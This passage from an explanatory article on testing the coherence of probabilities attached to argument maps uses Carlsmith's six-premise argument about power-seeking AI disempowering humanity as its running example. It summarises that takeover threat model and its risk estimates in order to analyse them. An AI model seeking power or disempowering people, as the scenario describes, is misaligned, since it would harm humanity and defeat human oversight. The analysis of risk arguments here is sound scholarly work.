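# Automated probability checks on argument maps, and what they show about AI risk estimates

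## Arguments with probabilities attached

An argument map is a diagram of an argument's premises, its conclusion and the links between them. Writers on uncertain subjects, such as the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes attach a probability to each statement in an argument, and language models can do the same. Software can then test whether the probabilities are consistent, meaning that they could all belong to a single probability distribution. The test uses only the probabilities and the logical links between the statements, so it doesn't require facts about AI or waiting to see what happens.

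### Credences and the links between them

Philosophers use the word credence for the probability that a person assigns to a statement, and it can also describe a probability that a language model states. A traveller who is 80% confident that tomorrow's ferry will sail has a credence of 0.8 that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists three axioms that credences must satisfy to count as probabilities. No credence may be negative. A statement that is true in every possible case, such as "the ferry will sail or it will not", must have a credence of 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. For example, a traveller who gives 0.7 to the ferry leaving on time and 0.1 to its leaving late must give 0.8 to its leaving at all.

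A conditional probability is the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. The usual formula divides the probability that both hold by the probability of the supposition:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero.

Suppose the traveller assigns a probability of 0.6 to a storm arriving overnight, and 0.5 to the operator cancelling the ferry if it does. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.3 that a storm arrives and the operator cancels the ferry.

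*Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* describes argument maps with the main conclusion at the top and lines connecting it to the reasons below. Each premise in these maps has its own box because each needs its own justification. Separate boxes also give each premise a place for its own credence. The traveller's map would have "the ferry will not sail" at the top and "a storm will arrive overnight" beneath it, with 0.6 in the lower box and 0.5 on the line between them.

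The traveller's three credences now contradict each other. Storms alone bring the probability of a cancellation to at least 0.3, so the probability that the ferry sails can be at most 0.7, but the traveller began with 0.8. A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them, and no distribution produces these three. The contradiction is possible only because the traveller included the 0.8, which is a redundant credence, meaning one whose value the other credences on the map already limit. Without it, any values for the storm and the cancellation would have been coherent.

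### Carlsmith's six premises

A prominent AI example comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first made the report public in April 2021. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that the models of the world they use to plan are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

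The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The one- and two-word labels in the table come from the philosopher David Thorstad's restatement in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Premise | Claim | Credence, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
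| 3. Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
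| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on all the premises before it, so the credences can be multiplied. The probability that premises 1 and 2 are both true is the probability of 1 times the probability of 2 given 1, and the same rule applies to each later premise in the table. Thorstad drops the conditions when he restates the argument and treats every premise as a free-standing claim. This does not matter for his purpose, which is to criticise the premises, but multiplying free-standing credences would give the right result only if the premises had no bearing on one another, and they clearly do. Carlsmith's credence in premise 4 is as high as 65% because he is already supposing that developers have strong reasons to build these systems and that the dangerous ones are tempting to deploy.

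He acknowledged that his reasons were uneven in depth. The 65% for premise 1 rests on forecasts of AI progress that he does not discuss in the report. He found premise 3 the hardest to estimate. He expected fully reliable systems to be very hard to build, but found it much harder to judge how often an unreliable one would get past testing and still look attractive. His reasons against premise 4 were the warning shots he expected the world to see first and the strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He put premise 5 at 40% because he thought it far from certain that damage on that scale would grow into the loss of everything. He admitted that he had not thought very much about premise 6.

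Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also listed ways the method might mislead. People may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may avoid very high credences, in which case every added premise lowers the total. The conclusion could also come true by a route that skips one of the premises, which makes the product a lower bound; he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

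In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. In November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future. This claim is broader than the 2021 one and does not mention 2070 or the six premises.

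A coherence test could not find anything wrong with the table alone. Any six numbers between 0 and 1 are consistent in a chain of this kind, because each concerns a question that the earlier ones leave open, and the 5% is just their product. A contradiction is possible only if there is also a redundant credence. Carlsmith supplies some in an appendix meant to guard against the effect of having many premises. There he reduces the argument to three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment turns out to be much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems (35%), and the dangerous systems disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). He gives this total as about 5% too.

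The short version gives 35% where the longer version gave 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and he expects that without them it would be harder for dangerous systems to look attractive. If strong incentives are present in 80% of cases and his credence in those cases is 40%, an overall figure of 35% implies 15% in the remaining cases, which is lower, as he expected.

The totals, however, are inconsistent. If all six premises are true, the three steps are true as well, so the three-step total should be at least as high as the six-premise total. Before rounding, the three-step total is 4.55% and the six-premise total is 5.14%. A strict test would mark the two versions as incoherent, even though Carlsmith tried to make his probabilities consistent. Raising the last credence in the three-step version from 20% to 23% removes the conflict. He stated nearly all his probabilities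 in increments of five percentage points and regarded small differences as noise, so rounding probably caused the conflict, which is no reason to think AI is more or less dangerous.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

People often confuse coherence, calibration and accuracy. Coherence is about how someone's probabilities relate to each other, while the other two are about how those probabilities relate to events.

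In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Accuracy is how close each forecast is to what happens. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better.

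A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If it rains on 50 of 100 days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 90% on 50 of those mornings, 45 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which turn out wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09. Both are coherent if they give the remaining probability to a dry day, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

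Coherence guarantees even less. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes an imaginary forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to that outcome and everything that follows from it, and 0 to everything else. These probabilities are absurd, but they satisfy every axiom, so a test would find no contradiction however many related questions about the market it included.

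Real forecasts can also be coherent but inaccurate, though less dramatically. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts on those threats and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was about AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to the result that occurred in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Giving 2.3% to an event and 97.7% to its absence is coherent. A single surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen, but across four measures of AI progress the superforecasters gave an average of only 9.7% to what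 occurred.

Someone whose probabilities contradict each other can still be close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of incoherence is a person with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. These add up to 1.05, so a bettor could profit from this person whatever happened. But if the statement is true, this person is much closer to the truth than someone who coherently gave 0.5 to each side.

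Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates credences in the standard Bayesian way must be confident of being well calibrated. Coherence does not guarantee that the forecasts will actually be well calibrated. Dawid thought the result damaging to the theory of coherence.

Checking for coherence cannot settle most disputes over AI risk. Thorstad surveys critics of Carlsmith's argument who doubt that anyone will be able to build such powerful systems by 2070, question whether the worst forms of disempowerment will occur, or deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself objects to the idea, which supports premises 3 and 4, that agents with very different goals would nearly all find power worth pursuing. He grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Someone he persuades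 might put premise 4 at 5% instead of 65%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 0.4%. Both sets of numbers are coherent, as any such chain is, so a reader has to look at the arguments to choose between them.

### Why test coherence at all

Existential risk forecasters cannot be judged by scoring their long-run predictions, because an estimate for 2070 can't be scored for decades, and if the catastrophe happens there may be no one left to score it. Scores on shorter-range questions did not provide a substitute in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and beliefs about long-run risks. The good short-range forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of those risks.

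Published estimates of AI risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, between 10% and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and between 10% and 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who added that anyone giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates differ partly because some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Axios also stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

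Checking for coherence is one of the few things an outsider can do with such numbers now. Forecasts can't be compared with outcomes until later, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, propose testing immediately whether a forecaster's answers to related questions agree. For example, if a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, we can tell before election day that something is wrong.

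However, a single figure such as Musk's 20% can't be tested for coherence, because any one number between 0 and 1 is coherent. A contradiction can appear only when an estimator breaks the figure into premises and then adds further credences that the premises already limit. This makes argument maps attractive, and several groups, including a panel of superforecasters, have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises.

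It is harder to say what a contradiction means. It may come from a real confusion, such as a failure to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and finding it may lead the estimator to rethink the subject. But the estimator can also remove it by changing one number by a few points, as with Carlsmith's 20%, and learn nothing about AI. A forecaster can even avoid most contradictions from the start by answering 50% to every question, which Paleka and colleagues point out is enough to pass several of their checks. Whether the checks expose bad estimates or merely produce consistent ones therefore depends on which kinds of error they can detect and on what people and models do with the results.

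## What each kind of link requires of the numbers

Software can find a contradiction on an argument map only where the links between statements limit the credences. Some links fix a credence exactly, some restrict it to a range, and some do not restrict it at all. The rules in the table follow from the probability axioms and the formula for conditional probability. P(A) is the credence in statement A.

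| Link | What coherence requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: B denies A | P(B) = 1 − P(A) | 0.8 for A means 0.2 for B |
| Implication: A guarantees C | P(C) is at least P(A) | 0.6 for A means at least 0.6 for C |
| Conjunction: "A and B" | At least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and at least 0; at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Disjunction: "A or B or both" | At least the larger of P(A) and P(B); at most P(A) + P(B), and at most 1 | 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.3 to 0.5 |
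| Options of which exactly one is true | The credences add up to 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 leave 0.2 for a third option |
| Valid argument from several premises | 1 − P(conclusion) is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities | Five premises at 0.9 give at least 0.5 |
| Chain of conditional premises | P(all true) equals the product; a conclusion they guarantee gets at least the product | 0.6, then 0.5, gives at least 0.3 |
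| Several routes, each sufficient | At least the likeliest route; at most the sum, if there are no other routes | 5%, 3% and 2% give 5% to 10% |
| Support without a guarantee | Nothing, from P(A) and P(C) alone | 0.9 for A allows any value for C |
| Attack, where both statements could be true | Nothing, from P(A) and P(B) alone | 0.7 for A allows any value for B |
| Attack, where they cannot both be true | P(A) + P(B) is at most 1 | 0.7 for A means at most 0.3 for B |

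### Negation, implication, "and" and "or"

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their credences must add up to 1. People can easily apply this rule to the wrong pair. "AI will benefit humanity" is not the negation of "AI will harm humanity", because AI could do both or neither. When Paleka and colleagues generated related forecasting questions for their checks, they used another language-model call to reject faulty sets, such as a pair in which the second question did not negate the first.

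The same reasoning applies to any list of options of which exactly one must be true. Part of such a list must also obey the addition axiom. Andrews and Sarkar give an example of a language model that violated the axiom when forecasting a stock's return. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation and 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation. It assigned 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, but the sum is 0.7833.

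If A implies C, then C must be at least as probable as A, because C is true in every case where A is true and may be true in others. For example, anyone who gives 10% to "AI will kill more than a billion people by 2070" must give at least 10% to "AI will kill more than a million people by 2070".

The separate credences in A and B limit the credence in "A and B" to a range. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, pictures a matchbox of length 1 with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise inside it. Together they measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7, and the overlap cannot be longer than the shorter match, 0.8. The matches stand for the probabilities of A and B, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, which is within the range but correct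 only if A and B are independent.

The bounds for "A or B" come from the identity

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

which subtracts the overlap because the sum counts it twice. A map that includes both the "and" and the "or" therefore permits a sharper test than the bounds do. Suppose someone gives 0.9 to A, 0.8 to B, 0.75 to both and 0.98 to at least one. The 0.75 is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the 0.98 is between 0.9 and 1, so each passes its own test. But the identity requires 0.95 for "A or B", so the four credences are incoherent.

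### Adams's bound for valid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. People are rarely certain of their premises, so it helps to know how much of their doubt a valid argument can pass on to the conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of probabilistic reasoning around the answer, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The improbability of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

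1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + (1 − P(A₂)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ)).

The proof needs only the rules above. Joining all the premises with "and" gives one long statement. Because the argument is valid, this statement guarantees the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the statement. The statement is false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities, since adding them counts any overlap more than once.

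If five premises each have a credence of 0.9, their improbabilities add up to 0.5, so the conclusion must get at least 0.5. A credence of 0.3 in the conclusion is a violation, but 0.55 is allowed, even though it is below 0.59, the product of the five credences. Multiplying assumes that the premises are independent, which coherence doesn't require. For example, in 100 equally likely cases, each premise could be false in ten, with no two false in the same case. Fifty cases would then contain a false premise, and the conclusion could be false in all fifty.

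Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this worst case is always possible if the argument needs all its premises. Once the premises' improbabilities add up to 1 or more, the conclusion can have any credence, including zero. Ten premises at 0.9 each reach that total, so Adams's bound is of little use for long arguments with moderately doubtful premises.

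The bound is also too loose when a conclusion would still follow without some of its premises. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every report, but "at least 600 are Democrats" would still follow if any 29 of the 629 reports were dropped. Suppose each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The simple sum is then 6.29, and a sum above 1 sets no lower limit on the probability of either conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a refined bound that divides each premise's improbability by the size of the smallest group of premises that contains it and whose removal would make the argument invalid. For "at least 600" that group has 30 members. The conclusion's improbability is then at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21, so its probability is at least 79%. A checker that used only the simple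 sum would accept a credence of 20% in that conclusion and miss the contradiction.

Both versions set only a minimum for the conclusion's probability. A valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion, so doubting the premises never requires doubting the conclusion.

### Chains and alternative routes

Carlsmith's six credences limit the conclusion only because they are conditional. If they were credences in six free-standing claims, their improbabilities would total 2.15, and Adams's bound would permit any credence in the conclusion. Adams and Levine remark that when an argument has conditional premises, a product of probabilities may limit the conclusion instead of a sum of improbabilities.

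Carlsmith's product, 5.1%, is the probability of catastrophe only if "catastrophe" means that all six premises come true. If it means any existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI by 2070, it also includes the routes he acknowledged that skip a premise, such as a developer deploying a dangerous system even though a safe one was no harder to build.

*Modus ponens* is the logicians' name for inferring C from A and "if A, then C". *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) gives the exact range for the uncertain case. If A has probability x, and C has probability y on the supposition that A is true, then P(C) can be anything from xy to xy + 1 − x. The range exists because nobody has said how probable C is if A is false. Calling that missing credence t,

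P(C) = xy + (1 − x)t,

and t can be anything from 0 to 1. For the traveller who gave 0.6 to a storm and 0.5 to a cancellation if it came, the probability of a cancellation is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the traveller adds that the operator has a 10% chance of cancelling in calm weather, the range shrinks to a single value, 0.34.

In Carlsmith's case, x is the 5.4% probability that the first five premises are true, and y is the 95% he gives to the last. The probability of catastrophe by any route can therefore be anywhere from 5.1% to 99.7%. An overall estimate of 7% is coherent with his six credences, but 4% is not. Even an estimate of 10% would require only about a 5% chance of catastrophe in the cases where the first five premises are not all true. A critic who finds an overall estimate higher than the product needs to check which outcomes the estimate covers before calling it a contradiction.

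An estimator can also list several routes to the same conclusion. Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, 3% to one from deliberate misuse and 2% to one from a war fought with AI weapons. The probability of a catastrophe by at least one of these routes must be between 5%, the figure for the most likely route, and 10%, the sum of all three. It is 10% if no two can happen together, and 5% if the other two happen only when the most likely one does. If the list leaves out a route, the total probability of catastrophe could be higher than 10%.

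The word "independent" causes trouble here. In argument mapping, two reasons are independent if each supports the conclusion without the other's help. In probability theory, two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Only the second meaning justifies the usual calculation, which multiplies the chances of avoiding each route and subtracts the result from 1:

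1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 0.097.

Misuse and power-seeking are independent reasons to expect a catastrophe, but very fast progress in AI could make both more likely. The estimator can then coherently give a total below 9.7%.

### Support and attack

Most lines on an everyday argument map mean something weaker than a guarantee, and two examples from Edgington show how much this matters. If someone is 90% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue, they must be at least 70% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the test is replaced with a tennis competition in which everyone plays everyone, and the credences for Mary beating John and John beating Sue stay the same, the credence that Mary beats Sue can be anything, even 0%, because Sue can beat Mary even when Mary beats John and John beats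 Sue.

The tennis results seem to support the conclusion that Mary will beat Sue, but the estimator has to state how strong that support is before it can be tested. Suppose the estimator gives Mary a 75% chance against Sue if the other two matches go as expected. Those two results have a joint probability of at least 0.7, so Mary's overall chance must be at least 0.7 × 0.75, or 52.5%. If the estimator also gives her chance when the two matches don't both go as expected, her overall chance must lie between the two conditional probabilities, because it is their weighted average.

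Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, suggest another way to deal with weak links, which is to add the missing premise to the diagram. They write about assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If the claims below a conclusion strongly suggest it without guaranteeing it, they reason, some premise must be missing. Once that premise has a credence, Adams's bound applies to the completed argument.

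Bloomfield and Rushby then go further than coherence requires by treating confidence in a claim as confidence that everything beneath it is true. For a claim that rests on six inputs at 0.9 each, they get 0.53 by multiplying the inputs and 0.40 by subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1, and they expect a reasonable estimate to be between the two. But a claim can be true even if one of its inputs is false, so a coherent estimator may give this one any credence from 0.40 to 1.

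The word "support" also has several technical meanings. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) lists deductive, necessary and evidential support among them. If A deductively supports C, accepting A means accepting C, so C's credence must be at least as high as A's. If A is necessary support for C, accepting C requires accepting A, so C's credence can be no higher than A's. An arrow marked only "support" could therefore imply either inequality, so the map has to specify which kind of support is meant before a checker can test the numbers.

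Researchers on probabilistic argumentation have studied attacks more closely. In their "epistemic approach", the diagram stays fixed and each argument on it gets a probability for how strongly someone believes it. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, compare several rules that such beliefs might obey. The table applies these rules to an argument with two attackers, believed to degrees 0.7 and 0.2. Both attackers are themselves attacked. The "preferential" rule comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*.

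| Rule | Requirement | Credence left for the attacked argument |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential | If attacker and target are both above 0.5, the target must be higher | Up to 0.5, or above 0.7 |
| Rational | If an attacker is above 0.5, the target is at most 0.5 | Up to 0.5 |
| Coherent | Target is at most 1 minus each attacker | Up to 0.3 |
| Semi-optimistic | An attacked argument gets at least 1 minus the sum of its attackers | At least 0.1 |
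| Justifiable | Coherent and semi-optimistic, and unattacked arguments get 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Involutary | Target equals 1 minus each attacker | None |

Hunter and Thimm's "coherent" rule, which applies to single attacks, has a misleading name, because credences can break it and still fit a probability distribution. The rule follows from the probability axioms only if the attacker and its target cannot both be true, and many objections can be true together with the claim they attack. For example, the warning shots that Carlsmith expected count against his premise 4, about trillion-dollar damage, without ruling it out. Someone could give 0.7 to "there will be clear warning shots" and still share his 65% for the premise, since the warnings might come and fail to prevent the damage. A checker that applied the "coherent" rule would report a violation, even though the two numbers fit a probability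 distribution.

The stricter rules have less to do with probability. The "justifiable" rule gives full belief to any argument that nobody has attacked, so a premise would become certain merely because no one had yet added an objection to the map. Hunter and Thimm point out that someone watching a debate may disbelieve an unattacked argument. They call the involutary rule over-constrained. It has no solution in the table because it would require both attackers to have the same credence. If A attacks both B and C, and B also attacks C, the rule requires every argument to have a credence of exactly 0.5.

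They prefer the rational rule for modelling audiences because it leaves people more freedom. But the average of two people's numbers can break the rule even when both people obey it. For example, if one person gives 1 to an attacker and 0.4 to its target, and another gives 0.4 and 0.8, the averages are 0.7 and 0.6. This can't happen with coherence in the ordinary sense, because the average of two probability distributions is always a probability distribution.

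These rules are best understood as definitions. In *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2020), whoever builds the model chooses the constraints that give "attack" and "support" their meaning. In *Epistemic attack semantics*, Thimm, Polberg and Hunter (2018) add probabilities for the attacks themselves, which allows for doubt about whether an objection counts against its target. When an estimator's credences break a chosen rule, the estimator may simply have understood the arrow differently from the person who drew it.

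### Why a check needs redundant credences

Even strict links produce no contradictions if the estimator gives only enough numbers to describe one distribution. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, divide a stock's possible return into four ranges. Three credences fix the probabilities of all four ranges and of every combination of them. Andrews and Sarkar ask for 14, so 11 are redundant. Adding questions can never lower the measured incoherence, and may reveal some that a smaller set missed.

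Bayesian networks show what happens when nothing is redundant. A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each statement has a table of its probabilities, one for every combination of truth and falsity among the statements whose arrows lead into it. The traveller's network has an arrow from "storm" to "cancellation" and three numbers: 0.6 for a storm, 0.5 for a cancellation if there is one, and 0.1 for a cancellation if there is not. Multiplying gives the probability of each possible case:

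- storm and cancellation: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- storm, no cancellation: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- no storm, cancellation: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- no storm, no cancellation: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The cases' probabilities are all non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 would produce one, as *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* also proves. Adding a statement to the network splits each existing case into two, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, and their probabilities add up to that of the original case. A network with every table filled in is therefore always coherent, even if its numbers are unreasonable. Software that builds such a network from a written argument and then calculates the probability of the conclusion cannot find a contradiction in its own output.

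Testing the network requires an estimate made independently of it. This network gives a probability of 0.34 that the ferry is cancelled and 0.66 that it sails. The traveller's original estimate of 0.8 for sailing contradicts that, but only because the traveller reached it separately. Someone who saw 0.66 on the screen and entered it as a direct estimate would pass the test without adding any information.

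*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) describes a test of language models designed to avoid this problem. In one type of question, the model reads an inspection log and must infer which of three faults a machine has. It then gives seven probabilities: a direct one for some further event, one for each fault, and one for the event given each fault. Each answer comes from a separate conversation, so the model cannot adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Five of the seven numbers would be enough to describe everything at issue. The other two make it possible to check whether the probabilities of the three faults add up to 1, and whether the direct probability matches the one calculated from the parts.

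An outside judgment can also conflict with a network because of the arrows the network leaves out. Describing six true-or-false statements completely takes 63 numbers. If the statements form a line in which each has an arrow only from the one before, the network needs just 11. Those 11 are enough only if, once we know whether a statement is true, the ones before it make no further difference to the next. An estimator who thinks they do make a difference may give a direct estimate that disagrees with the network, even though every number in the tables matches what the estimator believes. The mistake is then in the diagram, and changing the credences to remove the disagreement would hide it.

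## Testing a whole set of credences at once

A set of credences can satisfy every rule for pairs of statements and still fit no probability distribution. Ernst Specker illustrated this in 1960 with a parable, retold in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). A seer who does not want his daughter to marry shows each suitor three closed boxes and makes him predict which contain gems. Whichever two boxes the suitor then opens, exactly one contains a gem. Ordinary boxes could not behave like this, because among any three boxes, at least two either both contain gems or are both empty.

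Suppose a suitor gives 0.5 to a gem in each box and 0 to gems in both boxes of any pair. Boxes 1 and 2 cause no trouble on their own, since they could share one gem that is equally likely to be in either, and the same goes for the other two pairs. All the suitor's numbers are within the Fréchet bounds, which concern two statements at a time. But Szabó (2007), in *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities*, gives a further inequality that three statements must satisfy:

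P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1.

If exactly one of the statements is true, the left side equals 1. If two are true, it equals 2 − 1 = 1. If none or all three are true, it equals 0. Its average therefore can't exceed 1, but the suitor's numbers give 1.5.

Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, describes such cases as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent" and shows that if m statements cannot all be true, their credences can add up to at most m − 1. The suitor is certain, for each of the three pairs of boxes, that exactly one box is full. Those three claims cannot all be true, so their credences can total at most 2, but his total 3. Checking this limit for every combination of statements is impractical on a large map because the number of combinations grows so fast, so it is easier to look directly for a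 probability distribution that fits the credences.

### Atoms and a linear program

The nineteenth-century logician George Boole posed the general problem, and Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, put it into matrix form in 1986. The test has three steps:

1. List the atoms. An atom is one complete assignment of true or false to every statement on the map that the links permit.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each statement and a column for each atom. Enter 1 where the statement is true in that atom and 0 where it is false.
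3. Look for a probability for each atom such that, in every row, the probabilities of the atoms marked 1 add up to the stated credence.

If M is the matrix, p the list of credences and π the list of unknown probabilities, the third step is to solve

Mπ = p, with every πⱼ ≥ 0 and π₁ + π₂ + … = 1.

This is a linear program, a problem whose conditions are all linear equations or inequalities, and standard software can solve it. If a solution exists, the credences are coherent. The table gives the matrix for the suitor's six credences. Each column heading lists the boxes that are full.

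| Statement | Credence | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem in 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gem in 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gem in 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gems in 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gems in 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gems in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

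The last three rows force the last four atoms to have probability 0. The first three rows then require 0.5 each for "only box 1", "only box 2" and "only box 3". These add up to 1.5, so there is no solution.

Links between statements rule out some combinations of true and false. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The doctor's hypothesis leaves four possible combinations, three with two genes and one with all three, so patients must have at least two of the genes on average. But the data give an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the hypothesis is incompatible with the three figures together, although it is compatible with any two of them.

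The same program can calculate what the other credences imply for a statement that has no credence yet. It finds the smallest and largest probabilities the statement could have, rather than only looking for a solution. If that range is any narrower than 0 to 1, a credence in that statement would be redundant.

A set of credences that passes the full test has passed every possible coherence test of those numbers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the full test to a selection of separate checks. He adds that the credences should belong to a single agent, and suggests giving a language model one fixed role for each batch of questions. The same caution applies to people, because if one person supplies the credences for a map's premises and another the credence for its conclusion, the combined set can fail even though both people are coherent.

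### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting in the 1930s by treating each credence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A bettor may buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices. A Dutch book is a combination of purchases and sales that makes the bettor a profit in every atom. De Finetti's theorem is that a set of credences is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

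One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some distribution reproduces the credences, then each ticket's average value under that distribution equals its price. Every combination of tickets then has an average profit of zero, so no combination can make money in every atom.

The other half needs some geometry. A solution to the linear program expresses the list of credences as a weighted average of the matrix's columns. If there is no solution, the credences lie outside the region containing all such averages. That region has flat sides, so a flat surface can separate it from the credences, and the surface's slope gives the number of each ticket to buy or sell.

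A bettor sells the suitor one ticket on each box for 0.50, collecting 1.50 in total, and takes one ticket on each pair, which the suitor prices at zero. If one box is full, the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.50. If two are full, the bettor pays out 2, collects 1 on the pair and again keeps 0.50. If all are empty or all are full, the bettor keeps 1.50.

The theorem is useful even if nobody places these bets. Andrews and Sarkar point out that no one can trade on the forecasts they collected from language models, so they use the profit only to measure incoherence.

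### Arbitrage profit

A bettor who has found a Dutch book can double the profit by doubling the bets, so the profit means little without a limit on how much the bettor may stake. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total number of tickets bought and sold to 1, with fractions allowed. Writing bᵢ for the number of tickets on statement i, negative for sales, they define the arbitrage profit as

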